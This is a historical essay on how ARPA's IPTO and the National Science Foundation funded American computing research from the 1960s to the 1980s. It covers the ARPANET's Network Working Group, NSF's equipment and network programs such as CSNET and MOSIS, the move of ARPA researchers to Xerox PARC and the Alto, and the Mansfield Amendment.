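The ARPANET soon gave younger researchers a problem to solve together. The IMPs could carry a message from Utah to SRI, but the computers at each end needed common rules for starting an exchange and interpreting what arrived. Licklider had raised this problem in 1963, when he asked how computers that used different languages would determine each other's language.

ARPA left much of this to the sites. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, representatives of the first four began meeting in the summer of 1968 to work out the details. Steve Crocker, a graduate student at UCLA, led the representatives, who included Jeff Rulifson, the chief architect of Engelbart's system. They became the Network Working Group and circulated their proposals as numbered notes called Requests for Comments. Engineers still publish internet standards in this series.

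The group had to reach agreement, which the students' conferences did not, because a site that ignored the others' rules could not communicate with them. The network did more than Licklider's memo to make the centers adopt common conventions. The network also brought people into the office. Crocker later became an ARPA program manager, and Wessler, who had come from Utah, was back there by 1971.

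*The ARPA Network* (Roberts and Wessler, 1971) emphasized the benefits of sharing computers, programs and data, and argued that sharing within time-sharing systems had already made programmers more productive. Taylor said in 2008 that his main reason for proposing the network had been to connect the communities of users. He may well have thought so in 1966, because his 1988 account of the proposal to Herzfeld includes the same idea. But efficient use of expensive machines was easier to defend in public, and by 2008 the importance of networks for human contact was widely recognized.

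The network helped ARPA's researchers stay in touch. In April 1975, during his second term as director, Licklider sent them an email warning that ARPA's leaders were turning away from basic research. Twelve years earlier, he had needed a typed memo and a meeting in Palo Alto to reach a much smaller group.

### Was it a closed club?

The meetings were for people ARPA already funded, so a researcher without a contract also missed the early news of what others were planning. Members could influence who joined them. Before ARPA invited bids to build the IMPs, Taylor or Roberts asked Clark who could do it, and Clark said that only one person in the country could, Frank Heart of BBN. BBN later won the contract. Clark may have been right about Heart, but the other bidders had not been part of that conversation. Roberts turned to Kleinrock, with whom he had once shared an office at MIT, for help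 with the theory.

The members did not all think alike. Clark had opposed time-sharing, but Taylor still asked for his advice and Roberts took it. Kay pointed out that ARPA supported both Engelbart and McCarthy, who had very different ideas about what computers were for.

How well the circle picked up ideas from elsewhere is a better test of whether it was too closed. Paul Baran of the RAND Corporation had designed a distributed network, and RAND published his work in 1964. Donald Davies of Britain's National Physical Laboratory had independently developed a similar scheme. Roberts presented his plan at a computing conference in Gatlinburg, Tennessee, in October 1967, and Roger Scantlebury presented the British one there. Scantlebury reported afterwards that his laboratory's ideas seemed more advanced than any in the United States.

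Influenced by the British work, Roberts adopted Davies's word "packet" for the short pieces of a message and raised the planned speed of the lines from 2,400 bits a second to 50,000. This cut the time a packet of a thousand bits would take to cross each line from about 0.4 seconds to 0.02, so a packet could cross several lines without keeping the user waiting.

At Gatlinburg he also had what he remembered as his first detailed talk with Baran about the network, and he used Baran's method of routing messages as a starting point. Documents show that Baran's work entered the project within weeks. Elmer Shapiro of SRI recorded a version of the routing method in his minutes of a design meeting on October 9 and 10. In a letter from UCLA dated November 3, 1967, Kleinrock sent Roberts a summary of another meeting at RAND and confirmed the next one, in the office of either Baran or a colleague.

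Baran and Kleinrock remembered an earlier meeting about the network, in Washington that spring. Even that meeting would have come more than two years after RAND published Baran's design. During that time, ARPA was paying for research at RAND and holding yearly meetings of its contractors.

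## Who was left out, and what did the National Science Foundation do about it?

Baran worked at an institution with an ARPA contract, but researchers at most American universities did not. IPTO spent much of its university money at a few sites. Other departments relied more on NSF, which had paid for campus computers since the 1950s but offered little money for building experimental systems until 1981.

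### How concentrated was the money?

Any figure for the largest sites' share of IPTO's money is an estimate. The National Research Council says Project MAC received $25 million from 1963 to 1970, or about $3.1 million a year. It puts IPTO's budget at $15 million in 1965 and $23 million in 1970. Project MAC, Carnegie and Utah together received about $6 million a year in the late 1960s, between a quarter and a third of the office's budget. That sum excludes Stanford, whose total is unknown, and the budget includes large contracts with companies, so the leading sites' share of the university money alone was probably well above a third.

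These choices had a large effect because no other agency spent as much. The National Research Council found that within two years of IPTO's founding, ARPA was giving more to computer science research than all other federal agencies combined. From 1976 to 1995, the Defense Department as a whole provided about 60 percent of federal money for computer science research, and NSF provided about 20 percent.

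Doctorates were concentrated too. The National Academies' *Computing the Future* (1992) reports that the 12 top-ranked of 137 computer science departments awarded 27 percent of the field's doctorates in 1990–91, and the top 36 awarded 57 percent. Research equipment was even more concentrated. In 1988, 20 institutions owned 58 percent of it by value and another 127 owned the rest, so the 20 had, on average, almost nine times as much each as the others.

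These counts date from after IPTO closed, and they do not prove that ARPA caused the concentration, since well-known departments attract students and money anyway. Doctoral training had also spread by then, from 6 departments granting doctorates in computing in the United States and Canada in 1965 to 56 in 1975 and 148 in 1995.

The earliest departments must have supplied many of the professors for the later ones. More than half of new computing PhDs in the 1970s took academic jobs. In 1975, for example, 137 of the 242 whose employment was known did so. The fifty departments that began granting doctorates between 1965 and 1975 could hire from the few older programs, from industry, or from other fields such as mathematics. The figures do not show how many of their professors had trained at ARPA's sites.

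Research spending is still concentrated, though mostly in different places. Johns Hopkins, Carnegie Mellon, Georgia Tech and the University of Southern California had the largest computing research budgets in 2023 and together accounted for 29 percent of federally financed spending in the field, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Total and federally financed higher education R&D expenditures*. Of the four, only Carnegie had been one of IPTO's main university centers in the 1960s.

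### Why ARPA could ignore geography

ARPA's job was to supply the Defense Department with new technology, and a time-sharing system was equally useful to the military wherever it was built. Robert Taylor said the agency had "no commitment" to consider geography. NSF had a broader task. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation* quotes the instruction Congress gave the agency in 1950, to "promote the progress of science" and to advance national health, prosperity and welfare. With that charter, NSF would have had trouble explaining to most members of Congress why universities in their states received nothing.

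Concentration also caused problems for people who had benefited from it. The National Research Council points out that ARPA trained generations of young researchers but did little to help them continue the same work at other universities. A new professor who had used one of ARPA's large machines for a thesis might move to a department that had nothing like it, and an ordinary NSF grant was far too small to buy a comparable machine.

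The Council thinks this had an unintended benefit. Graduates who could not expect a career in ARPA's laboratories took its methods and tools elsewhere, which brought them into civilian use sooner. That is plausible for graduates who joined companies, but a professor without a suitable computer probably had to change research subject.

### Computers for everyone else

NSF began with divisions for physics, chemistry and biology but none for computing. It first regarded computers as equipment for other sciences. In the 1950s it noted that university researchers outside defense work had little access to computing power, and in 1956 it began helping universities set up computing centers. Annual spending on these centers rose from $200,000 in 1958 to $10.6 million in 1968, and the total through 1970 was $66 million.

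*Arming American scientists* (Aspray and Williams, 1994) credits NSF with a major role in establishing computing facilities on American campuses for research and teaching. Other federal agencies also paid for computers through their research contracts, and one study estimated that federal agencies together supplied about half the support for campus computing in 1963. But the other agencies usually wanted the machines for their own projects, while NSF let universities use the computers it funded for any kind of science.

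Some of NSF's money also helped computing research. The agency supported Philip Morse's early work on time-sharing at MIT because time-sharing would let more people use the computers it was already funding. An NSF grant also paid for the design of CTSS, the time-sharing system that Project MAC, IPTO's largest university laboratory, started with.

NSF's direct support for computer science was small at first and came from its mathematics program. By 1955 it was funding recursion theory, the mathematical study of what a step-by-step procedure can compute. This research needed little equipment, so it suited NSF's practice of giving modest grants to individuals.

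### From computing services to computer science

In 1967 NSF combined its computing programs in the Office of Computing Activities. At first the new office still spent mostly on computing services.

In 1968 the office began helping universities start computer science programs. It spent $12.3 million over three years on training, curriculum development and teaching by computer. Some of the money paid for conferences and studies on what students should learn. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the field's main professional society, provided a syllabus for new undergraduate degrees in *Curriculum 68*, which influenced many of the departments founded in the 1970s.

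The number of bachelor's degrees in computer science rose from 89 in 1966 to 42,000 in 1986. Employers' demand for programmers probably explains most of this growth. Still, NSF was preparing universities to teach large numbers of students, which IPTO had not tried to do.

In the early 1970s, NSF stopped funding computing centers and moved its educational programs to another division. It also raised its spending on basic computing research from $4.1 million in 1971 to $9 million in 1973, which partly made up for cuts at the Defense Department. The National Research Council says the computing office's total budget fell by half between 1972 and 1973, to $10 million. The National Academies, of which the Council is part, had earlier described the computing budget as unchanged. In both accounts, more of the money went to computer science.

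By 1977 NSF's computer science section was the largest federal funder of basic research in the field. In its 1979 budget request, NSF told Congress that it provided about 80 percent of the support for theoretical computer science, apart from numerical analysis, and half of the federal support for software systems. A theorist at a university without an ARPA contract could thus have a normal research career, but someone who wanted to build a new kind of computer or operating system had fewer options.

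### The Feldman report

On November 2, 1978, NSF held a workshop in Washington on experimental computer science, which involves building computer systems and studying how they behave. The resulting report became known as the Feldman report, after one of its editors, Jerome Feldman. At least two of its co-authors had seen what generous funding could do. Ivan Sutherland had run IPTO, and Gordon Bell had helped plan C.mmp at Carnegie with ARPA's money.

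Bell, Galler and colleagues prepared *Rejuvenating experimental computer science* (1979) by asking every doctorate-granting computer science department in the country about its problems, then sending the departments a draft to criticize. According to the National Academies' summary, the report's main complaint was that too many universities lacked adequate equipment. Computers also went out of date quickly, so a department could not solve the problem with a single purchase.

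The shortage probably reinforced itself. A department with an old computer could not easily train students to build new systems, and it could not easily do the preliminary work that would win a grant for a better machine. The number of computer science doctorates awarded had stopped growing around 1976, while undergraduate numbers were rising fast. Poor equipment may not have been the main reason doctorates stopped growing, since graduates could also get attractive jobs in industry.

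ACM's leaders wrote about the "crisis in experimental computer science" to NSF's director, Richard Atkinson, and to other officials in the administration and Congress. The campaign seems to have had some effect. In a 1980 letter, *What is experimental computer science*, ACM's president welcomed new NSF programs and growing cooperation between NSF and ARPA. He added that experts still disagreed about what "experimental computer science" meant, which must have made it harder to decide which proposals deserved funding.

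### Paying for equipment

NSF already had a small program to buy basic computers for computer science departments. It responded to the Feldman report mainly with the larger Coordinated Experimental Research program. The National Academies date the program's start to 1979 and the National Research Council to 1981, the first year the program spent money. By 1985 the program had spent $53.9 million, mostly on equipment that several research projects in a department could share. It also helped departments recruit and keep professors and technicians.

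These awards resembled IPTO's more than NSF's usual grants. Under the program's successor, a department's first award was $2 million to $4 million over five years, or $400,000 to $800,000 a year. The successor's 1991 budget was about $16.5 million, enough for roughly 20 to 40 departments at that rate. NSF chose universities that already had strong computing programs, so most of the country's doctoral departments would still not have received an award.

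The National Academies judged these and similar efforts largely successful. In 1988, the 127 institutions outside the top 20 had bought 62 percent of their research equipment within the previous two years, compared with 52 percent at the top 20. This suggests that poorer departments were getting modern machines, although the percentage may be high partly because they had owned so little before. They were still far behind in the total value of their equipment. When a grant ended after five years, a department that could not renew it had to pay for maintenance and replacements itself.

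### CSNET

The ARPANET created another division between departments, because it had only 23 sites by 1971. NSF was slow to offer everyone else something similar, partly because the Nixon administration thought computer networks were a matter for private business.

In the early 1980s NSF used part of the equipment program's budget to start CSNET, a network for computer scientists whose universities were not on the ARPANET. CSNET combined the ARPANET, a commercial network called Telenet, and PhoneNet, which carried only email. Departments could therefore correspond with the rest of the field without an ARPA contract.

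By 1985 CSNET linked more than 170 universities, companies and government research organizations. It used less than 10 percent of the equipment program's budget, or less than about $5.4 million over five years. That is at most around $32,000 per organization, roughly the size of one NSF research grant in Feigenbaum's early years at Stanford. CSNET merged with another academic network, BITNET, in 1987 and continued operating until 1991. Its success encouraged NSF to build NSFNET, which opened in 1986 and eventually connected hundreds of colleges and universities.

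NSF widened access to another ARPA service in much the same way. Around 1980 ARPA began supporting MOSIS, which let university researchers have small numbers of computer chips made. They sent in designs over the ARPANET, and MOSIS combined many designs in one production run to divide the cost. Finished chips came back in 4 to 10 weeks, soon enough for students to test them within a term. At first only ARPA's chip researchers and other defense contractors could use MOSIS. NSF took over its administration in 1982, then opened it to NSF-funded researchers and more universities. By 1989 researchers at more than 360 institutions had used it.

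The table brings together NSF's main computing programs, with amounts from the National Research Council.

| Program | Cost | Who it reached | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing centers | $66 million, 1958–70 | Universities across the country | Computers for research and teaching in many sciences |
| Regional networks | $5.3 million in 1968 | Universities in the same region | Smaller universities could use larger machines |
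| Education and training | $12.3 million, 1968–70 | New computer science programs; number unclear | Training and new curricula |
| Basic research grants | $9 million in 1973 | Mostly individual researchers | Largest federal source for basic computer science by 1977 |
| Basic departmental equipment | $13.1 million, 1977–85 | Computer science departments; number unclear | Ordinary research computers |
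| Coordinated Experimental Research | $53.9 million, 1981–85 | Perhaps 20 to 40 departments at a time by 1991 | Newer equipment outside the top 20 |
| CSNET | Under 10 percent of the line above | Over 170 organizations by 1985 | Email for sites without the ARPANET; encouragement for NSFNET |

### Was concentration the better policy?

Some computing research is impossible on a small budget. Project MAC's $3.1 million a year would have paid for about a hundred ordinary NSF grants of $30,000. Those grants might have supported a hundred professors and their students, but no single grant would have been enough to buy a large computer or hire the programmers to write an operating system for it. Building a system also takes several years, so the team needs to know that the money will last. The National Research Council concludes that concentrated funding helped create groups large and stable enough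 to make significant advances.

IPTO also had few candidates to choose from in the early 1960s. There were only six doctoral departments in 1965, so spreading the money evenly across the country would have given much of it to universities that had hardly begun computing research. This defense weakened as the field grew. By 1975 there were fifty more doctoral departments, many of which could have used a large grant.

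The main argument against concentration is that early success made later success easier. When DARPA began a large program in chip design in the late 1970s, it considered the track records of researchers and their institutions. Companies that supported Stanford's chip research often paid for professors who were starting in new areas and did not yet have the record DARPA wanted. A researcher at a less famous university would have had more trouble finding such a sponsor. But DARPA's first dozen or so chip projects did include some newer sites, such as Mississippi State University and the University of North Carolina, as well as MIT, Stanford and Carnegie.

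It is harder to tell whether concentration also kept talented students out. Among people who earned computer science doctorates in 1989 and whose undergraduate colleges could be classified, 43 percent came from the largest research universities. But 30 percent came from liberal arts colleges or from universities that did not grant doctorates, so a student did not have to start at a famous research university to reach graduate school. These figures, from the National Academies, cover little more than half of that year's graduates and do not separate ARPA's main centers from other doctoral departments. Admissions at those centers may have been narrower.

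Peer review left good research unfunded too. NSF's computing directorate accepted 26 percent of proposals in 1989 and 30 percent in 1990, while some of its current and former officials guessed that about half of the proposals would have produced good science. The median award, adjusted for inflation, fell by about a fifth between 1985 and 1990. Funding more proposals from the same budget would have made awards smaller still.

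Many computer scientists think the two agencies complemented each other, with ARPA building large systems at a few places and NSF supporting individuals, theory and teaching at many. Patent citations provide some evidence for this. The National Research Council examined the computing papers cited in American patents granted in 1993 and 1994, and found that NSF accounted for 22 percent of their funding acknowledgments and DARPA for 6 percent. The figures suggest that small, scattered grants produced research that industry could use. They do not show that NSF mattered more, because DARPA's influence often came through working systems and trained people, which a count of papers misses.

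For most of the 1970s, a professor at a university without ARPA funding could get a grant for theory and time on a shared campus computer, but had little chance of getting the money to build a large experimental system. ARPA and the National Science Foundation complemented each other much better in the 1980s, when CSNET and MOSIS gave many universities access to the networking and chip fabrication that ARPA had first provided to a few.

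## How did ARPA's researchers reach Xerox PARC and the computer industry?

In the 1970s, many of the researchers ARPA had paid to build experimental systems moved to companies, while most universities could not afford to build such systems. A large group went to the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), which the copier company Xerox opened in 1970. Robert Taylor recruited many of them, and they built the Alto, a personal computer with a graphical screen and a network connection. Others went into computer graphics, and a later group started companies that made workstations, powerful computers for one person.

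### Why Taylor left, and how Xerox found him

Taylor said he left ARPA in 1969 because he was sure the ARPANET would work. The Los Angeles Times' *Robert W. Taylor, visionary figure in the birth of personal computing* (2017) gives another reason: he had become disaffected as ARPA lost its independence and turned to projects connected with the Vietnam War.

Taylor had worked on one of these projects himself. Around 1967, President Johnson was receiving contradictory supply reports from Vietnam, which at one point implied that American forces had captured a third of the world's sugar. ARPA sent Taylor to Saigon to find out why. Each military service was using its own definitions, so he hired SDC to design a single system. In his 2008 Computer History Museum interview, Taylor said he had believed in the war at first, but told Charles Herzfeld after his second trip that the United States had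 no business there. Herzfeld left ARPA in 1967, so Taylor must have stayed about two years after that conversation. The war may have made him want to leave, but the timing probably depended on the ARPANET's progress.

Taylor spent a year at the University of Utah, combining several research projects into one laboratory, and did not much enjoy it. Then George Pake, the physicist setting up PARC, asked him for advice. Pake had heard about Taylor from Wesley Clark, whose group he had earlier helped bring to Washington University in St. Louis.

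Pake expected PARC's computer researchers to support Scientific Data Systems (SDS), which Xerox had recently bought. Taylor told him that nobody good would come to do that. Taylor had dealt with SDS while at ARPA, when he offered the company a time-sharing system that Berkeley's Project Genie had built on an SDS computer. The head of SDS, Max Palevsky, said time-sharing would never work, and Taylor told him to get out. One of Palevsky's employees then demonstrated the system to possible customers from a terminal in Taylor's office and found 19 buyers. SDS gave in, and Taylor said the resulting computer, the 940, became the company's most successful product.

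Taylor suggested that Xerox bring computers into the office, where it already sold copiers. Pake showed little reaction, but a few weeks later he offered Taylor a job. In *Personal Distributed Computing*, a history of the Alto, Butler Lampson (1988) recalls that Xerox was interested because copiers seemed unlikely to remain a fast-growing business into the 1980s and it wanted the technology for electronic offices. Lampson had worked on Project Genie and became one of PARC's leading designers.

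Pake thought the head of the computer science laboratory should have a doctorate, which Taylor lacked. Taylor did not mind, since he wanted to spend his time with researchers rather than executives. He recruited Jerome Elkind of BBN as the official head and took the title several years later.

### Recruiting from ARPA's contractors

Taylor first recruited from the Berkeley Computer Corporation, which members of Project Genie had started. It was running out of money, and he knew its best people because he had funded them while at ARPA. Lampson, Charles Thacker, Peter Deutsch, James Mitchell and Richard Shoup all came to PARC. Mitchell and Shoup had earned their doctorates at Carnegie, which also had an ARPA-funded group.

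| Person | Earlier ARPA-supported site | Main work at PARC |
|---|---|---|
| Jerome Elkind | BBN | First head of the computer science laboratory |
| Butler Lampson | Berkeley | The Alto's overall design and operating system |
| Charles Thacker | Berkeley | The Alto's hardware |
| Peter Deutsch | Berkeley | Programming systems |
| James Mitchell | Carnegie | The programming language Mesa |
| Edward McCreight | Carnegie | The Alto's disk controller |
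| Alan Kay | Utah | The programming system Smalltalk |
| Patrick Baudelaire | Utah | Graphics software |
| Bill English | SRI | An experimental office system |
| Robert Metcalfe | MIT | The network Ethernet |
| Severo Ornstein | Washington University and BBN | A laser printer and a successor to the Alto |

Some of the people in the table had closer ties to ARPA than others. Lampson and Thacker had built a major system under an ARPA contract, while McCreight had earned his doctorate in a department that ARPA supported and then worked at Boeing. But Lampson says that people from ARPA's projects formed the core of the laboratory.

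The new laboratory needed a computer, and Pake assumed it would buy the Sigma 7 from SDS. The researchers wanted a PDP-10 from Digital Equipment, a bitter competitor of SDS, because it could run TENEX, an operating system that BBN had written under an ARPA contract. Taylor proposed a debate. Pake listened while Lampson, Thacker and Mitchell questioned the Sigma 7's designers, and he concluded that his researchers knew what they were doing. They built a copy of the PDP-10 instead, because buying from a competitor would have embarrassed Xerox. They called it MAXC, with a silent C, after Max Palevsky.

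Building MAXC taught the group to make computers and gave it a network of local suppliers. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc’s Engineers on How They Invented the Future*, most of the memory chips PARC bought from Intel did not work, so Thacker built a machine to test them. Intel later used a version of the tester on its own production line. MAXC also connected PARC to the ARPANET, so the researchers could easily keep in touch with the groups they had left.

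### Where the Alto came from

MAXC was still a time-sharing computer. Taylor wanted one designed around its display, but by his account Lampson, Thacker and the others took a couple of years to understand what he meant. In December 1972, *Why Alto* (Lampson, 1972) asked Xerox for money to build such machines. *Alto* (Thacker, McCreight and colleagues, 1979) dates the design to early 1973 and describes the machine as an experiment in personal computing. Because the group already had suppliers, it could build the machine in about four months.

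The Alto controlled each dot on its screen with one bit of memory, so a program could draw letters of any shape, or pictures, by changing the bits. The screen had 606 by 808 dots, or nearly half a million. The computer science laboratory's Altos usually had about a million bits of memory, and a full screen took up almost half of it. A 50,000-bit-per-second ARPANET line would have taken about ten seconds to send one screen, so the computer had to be close to its user.

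Such a screen also undermined the original argument for time-sharing. Licklider had reasoned that a fast computer could serve many slow people, since each spent most of the time thinking. Lampson answered that this was true only while people accepted slowly printed text. People can spot a pattern on a page in a fraction of a second, and even a computer serving one person could barely produce pages that fast. Still, Lampson saw the Alto as a continuation of Licklider's plan for people and computers to work as partners.

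Much of the way people used the Alto, including the mouse and on-screen editing, came from Engelbart's laboratory at SRI, which ARPA had helped to fund. Engelbart's system was called NLS, and Kay (2001) recalled that one of PARC's first projects was titled "Implementing NLS On A Minicomputer". Bill Duvall, who had worked on NLS, came from SRI to work on it. The Alto system left out NLS's quick links between documents, however, because nobody could see how to make them work well on such a small machine.

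Kay's ideas came partly from Utah, where he and Ed Cheadle had designed a small desktop computer called the FLEX Machine. In a text published by Dynamicland (2014), he credited Cheadle with getting him into personal computing and traced many of his later ideas to ARPA's researchers. At PARC he wanted a notebook-sized computer for children, the Dynabook. Nobody could build one then, so Kay spent some of his group's budget on the first Altos as a substitute. His group wrote Smalltalk for the Alto and developed its overlapping windows, which let a user keep several documents partly visible on one screen.

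Some of the ideas behind the Alto and its software came from outside IPTO. *The Early History of Smalltalk*, Kay's own account, covers Simula, a programming language from Norway. Lampson based the Alto's first operating system on one by Joseph Stoy and Christopher Strachey of Oxford. The Alto switched its hardware rapidly between tasks, an idea Clark had used in the TX-2 at Lincoln Laboratory in the 1950s, before IPTO existed. Thacker and McCreight thought they had invented the method until Clark corrected them.

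Ethernet, which connected the Altos within a building, also drew on ARPA's work. Xerox hired Metcalfe to connect PARC to the ARPANET, and data from the University of Hawaii's radio network helped him design Ethernet. In Hawaii, a computer sent a packet whenever it had one ready, and sent it again if no acknowledgement came back. If two packets overlapped, both were useless. A packet got through only if no other packet started while it was being sent or during an equal period just before. When packets are sent at random times, such a channel can carry successful ones at most about 18 percent of the time.

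On Ethernet, a computer first listened to the cable and waited if another was sending. If two started at almost the same moment, both stopped and waited a random time before trying again. This wasted much less of the cable's capacity. *Ethernet*, a PARC technical report, describes a working network of 100 machines along a kilometer of cable. ARPA had paid for the Hawaiian network, but Xerox paid for Ethernet. Metcalfe and David Boggs developed it at PARC with help from Thacker and Lampson.

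Laser printing had the weakest connection to ARPA. Gary Starkweather was working on a laser copier at a Xerox laboratory in New York state, where his boss thought the project was a waste of time. When Taylor heard about it, he urged PARC to bring Starkweather to California, because a laser that could mark paper could also print what a computer sent it. Starkweather built the part that scanned the laser across the page, and PARC's computer researchers built the machinery that turned text into instructions for the laser.

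Xerox's largest contribution was to pay for many computers before they made commercial sense. Lampson's group tried to build systems five to ten years before anyone could sell them at a reasonable price. Lampson estimated that an Alto would have cost $40,000 as a product in 1974, while a personal computer with four times the Alto's memory and storage but half its display cost about $3,500 in 1984. At the 1974 price, PARC's 150 Altos would have cost $6 million, about what Project MAC received from ARPA in two years, though Xerox presumably built them for less.

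### Which of IPTO's habits did Taylor keep?

At PARC, Taylor still looked for people before projects. He often visited universities and asked professors and graduate students who the best students were. He also preferred teams that could build whole systems. According to Lampson, the Alto's software had no grand plan. People developed its parts independently and kept them reasonably consistent by talking every day. They used their own systems for ordinary work, as researchers at MIT had done with time-sharing.

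Pake protected this freedom by keeping the rest of Xerox from interfering with Taylor, much as ARPA's directors had protected the heads of IPTO.

But Taylor gave researchers much more say in judging each other than they had had at IPTO. A job candidate gave a talk to the whole laboratory and then met as many researchers as possible one at a time. Taylor then held a meeting where the researchers argued about whether to hire the candidate. Every year, researchers described their work in a page or two, and colleagues who knew the work wrote comments, which Taylor used in setting raises. Every few years he asked everyone to sort their colleagues into four groups by quality, and he tried to find other jobs for people whom several colleagues had put in the bottom group, a practice he admitted might sound cold.

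### From PARC to other companies

Xerox made little money from the Alto. History of Computer Communications' *Personal Distributed Computing* contrasts this with how SAGE, an air defense system, had helped IBM. In the late 1970s PARC's researchers demonstrated the Alto to Xerox executives and their wives in Florida. Taylor remembered the women eagerly trying the machines while the men stood by the walls, and thought many of the men regarded typing as secretaries' work. Xerox announced a commercial successor, the Star, in 1981. The Star was slow and expensive, and Taylor said Xerox chose its worst-performing copier salesmen to sell it.

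Other companies made better use of the work. Metcalfe left to found 3Com, which sold Ethernet equipment. Charles Simonyi, who had written most of the Alto's text editor, Bravo, went to Microsoft and developed Word. John Warnock and Charles Geschke founded Adobe after working at PARC on Interpress, a language for describing printed pages. Taylor first said in an interview that they had taken their product PostScript from Xerox. When asked whether he meant Interpress, he agreed that they had created PostScript at Adobe but insisted that they had taken the ideas.

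Hints from PARC's researchers may well have improved later versions of TCP/IP, the rules that allow separate networks to form the internet. PARC had its own rules for this, called PUP, but Xerox's lawyers would not let researchers describe them to outsiders. By Taylor's account, when Vinton Cerf held meetings at Stanford in about 1975 to design a standard, the Xerox researchers could only point out problems with other people's suggestions. Eventually someone said, "You guys have already done this, haven't you?" Taylor concluded that much of TCP/IP came from PUP. That goes too far, because Cerf and Robert Kahn had published their basic design in 1974.

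### The Utah companies

Utah's graduates took ARPA-funded graphics research into several companies, though often slowly. Evans and Sutherland, which two Utah professors had founded, built graphics systems and later flight simulators. It could sell expensive machines to a few customers, and it gave former students work in graphics before a larger market existed. Warnock worked there before he went to PARC.

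Edwin Catmull finished his doctorate in 1974 and ran graphics groups at the New York Institute of Technology and Lucasfilm before he helped found Pixar in 1986. Pixar released *Toy Story*, the first feature-length computer-animated film, in 1995, more than twenty years after ARPA's last large Utah contract began. The National Research Council notes that methods of shading three-dimensional images, developed with defense money, did not reach consumer products until the 1990s. It dates the methods to the 1960s, although Gouraud's method appeared in 1971.

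ARPA had supported the department where Catmull and Warnock trained, but Pixar and Adobe also depended on money and ideas from elsewhere. A private university and a film company supported Catmull for more than ten years, and Warnock worked on printing at Xerox.

### Chips and workstations

DARPA began its chip-design program in the late 1970s partly on the advice of Sutherland, a former head of IPTO who was by then at Caltech and had co-written a 1976 study for the agency on making much denser chips. His colleague Carver Mead and Lynn Conway of PARC worked out simplified rules for laying out circuits, so that designers did not have to know every detail of how a particular factory made its chips. Conway taught the method at MIT in 1978. The next year PARC collected student designs from several universities over the ARPANET and had them made together, an experiment that led to DARPA's MOSIS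 service.

The program helped universities design RISC processors. RISC stands for "reduced instruction set computer", a processor with a small set of simple instructions. Software may need more instructions than on a conventional processor, but the chip can carry out most of them faster, and a small team can design it. David Patterson's group at Berkeley and John Hennessy's at Stanford both built RISC chips with DARPA's support in the early 1980s. IBM had already built an experimental RISC computer, the 801, in the 1970s, but it was slow to make a successful product from the idea.

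At Stanford, James Clark, a Utah graduate, used DARPA money to design the Geometry Engine, a chip that did the arithmetic for moving and turning three-dimensional objects on a screen. He left to found Silicon Graphics. Another DARPA-supported project at Stanford produced the SUN workstation, which Andreas Bechtolsheim designed as a graduate student. He was one of the founders of Sun Microsystems in 1982, along with Bill Joy, who had worked on Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system under a DARPA contract.

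Sun's first machines used ordinary Motorola processors. In 1987 the company adopted a RISC design based partly on Berkeley's research, while Silicon Graphics used processors from Hennessy's company, MIPS. Taylor said Sun's founders had also taken the Alto's architecture with them. Sun's machines did resemble the Alto, since both were single-user computers with a detailed display and an Ethernet connection, but Sun could use a cheap processor that had not existed when the Alto was built in 1973.

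### The "tire tracks" charts

In 1995 a National Research Council committee drew a chart of connections like these, which computer scientists nicknamed "tire tracks" for its parallel lines. Each row covers a subject, such as time-sharing, graphics or RISC. Separate lines show when universities did research, when industry did research, when commercial products were available, and when the market reached a billion dollars a year. Arrows show the movement of ideas and people. Later committees updated the chart.

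The charts are evidence that companies invented technologies themselves as well as selling what universities invented. In databases, for example, IBM developed the relational model, which stores information in linked tables, but delayed selling it because it would compete with IBM's existing products. The National Science Foundation paid for a Berkeley project called Ingres that improved the technology, and members of the project later founded or joined many of the companies that sold it.

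But the committee chose subjects that had already produced large industries. Estimating how often public research leads to an industry would also require counting the publicly funded subjects that produced none. The length of a line shows how long research lasted, but not how much it cost or how good it was. An arrow from a university to a company doesn't show whether the company would have had the idea anyway. The Council's 1999 history likewise acknowledges that the historical record can't show what would have happened without federal money.

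The charts also cannot show how much credit ARPA deserves. The Alto appears as industrial research because Xerox paid for it, even though former ARPA researchers led the work. University research may have depended on NSF or company money. Sutherland co-chaired the committee that drew the original chart, and he had a personal interest in how people judged ARPA's work.

### What did the universities lose?

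Nobody seems to have measured how much teaching and research universities lost to PARC. Much of Berkeley's Genie group had already left for the group's own company, which failed, so Xerox was only partly to blame for that loss. PARC hurt SRI more directly, because English and others left Engelbart's laboratory for PARC while the laboratory was still trying to develop NLS. Carnegie was badly short of professors around 1970, but its best-known loss, Alan Perlis, went to Yale rather than PARC.

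PARC could offer people who wanted to build large systems a steady budget, its own hardware workshop and colleagues who worked on nothing else. A professor who stayed at a university had courses to teach and, after the early 1970s, could count less on ARPA's money. But PARC's researchers took on far fewer students than a university department would have, and Xerox's lawyers could keep the researchers' results secret.

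PARC helped universities in return. Academics spent sabbaticals there, and Forest Baskett of Stanford worked in Taylor's laboratory before starting a laboratory at Digital Equipment that built the company's first RISC machine. Xerox also gave MIT, Carnegie and Stanford 18 Altos each, with laser printers and Ethernet. Paul McJones, a former Xerox employee who interviewed Taylor, called the Altos a "total game changer" for the universities that got them. All three already had ARPA's support, and most other departments had to wait until the 1980s, when companies such as Sun sold similar machines.

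## Why did the freedom end?

IPTO lost its freedom gradually between 1969 and 1986. Congress asked the Pentagon to show that its research had a military purpose, inflation reduced what ARPA could buy, and a new ARPA director demanded results the services could use. The office had plenty of money again by the early 1980s, but much of it came with deadlines. A 1984 contracting law made it harder for program managers to plan projects with the researchers they hoped to fund.

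### The Mansfield Amendment

By 1969 the Vietnam War had led to protests against military research on campuses, and its cost was squeezing the Pentagon's research budgets. Senator Mike Mansfield, the majority leader, thought civilian agencies should pay for science with no clear military use. His amendment, section 203 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-121* (1969), barred the Pentagon from using money authorized by that act for any research project or study without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation."

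Later summaries often misstate the amendment. Section 203 does not mention basic research, and a project could continue if someone could show its military connection, but Gilliam describes the amendment as a proposal to stop the Defense Department from doing any basic research. The National Research Council misquotes the test as "direct or apparent," which would have been easier to pass. The word "specific" probably caused IPTO the most trouble, because Licklider had justified his program by saying that better computing would help commanders in general, without identifying a particular military operation.

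The restriction applied to one year's money, about $7.2 billion for research, development and testing. The next year Congress required only that the work have, in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense, a potential relationship to a military function. Telepolis argues that the amendment did lasting harm, because officials kept pressing for applications after Congress had weakened the requirement.

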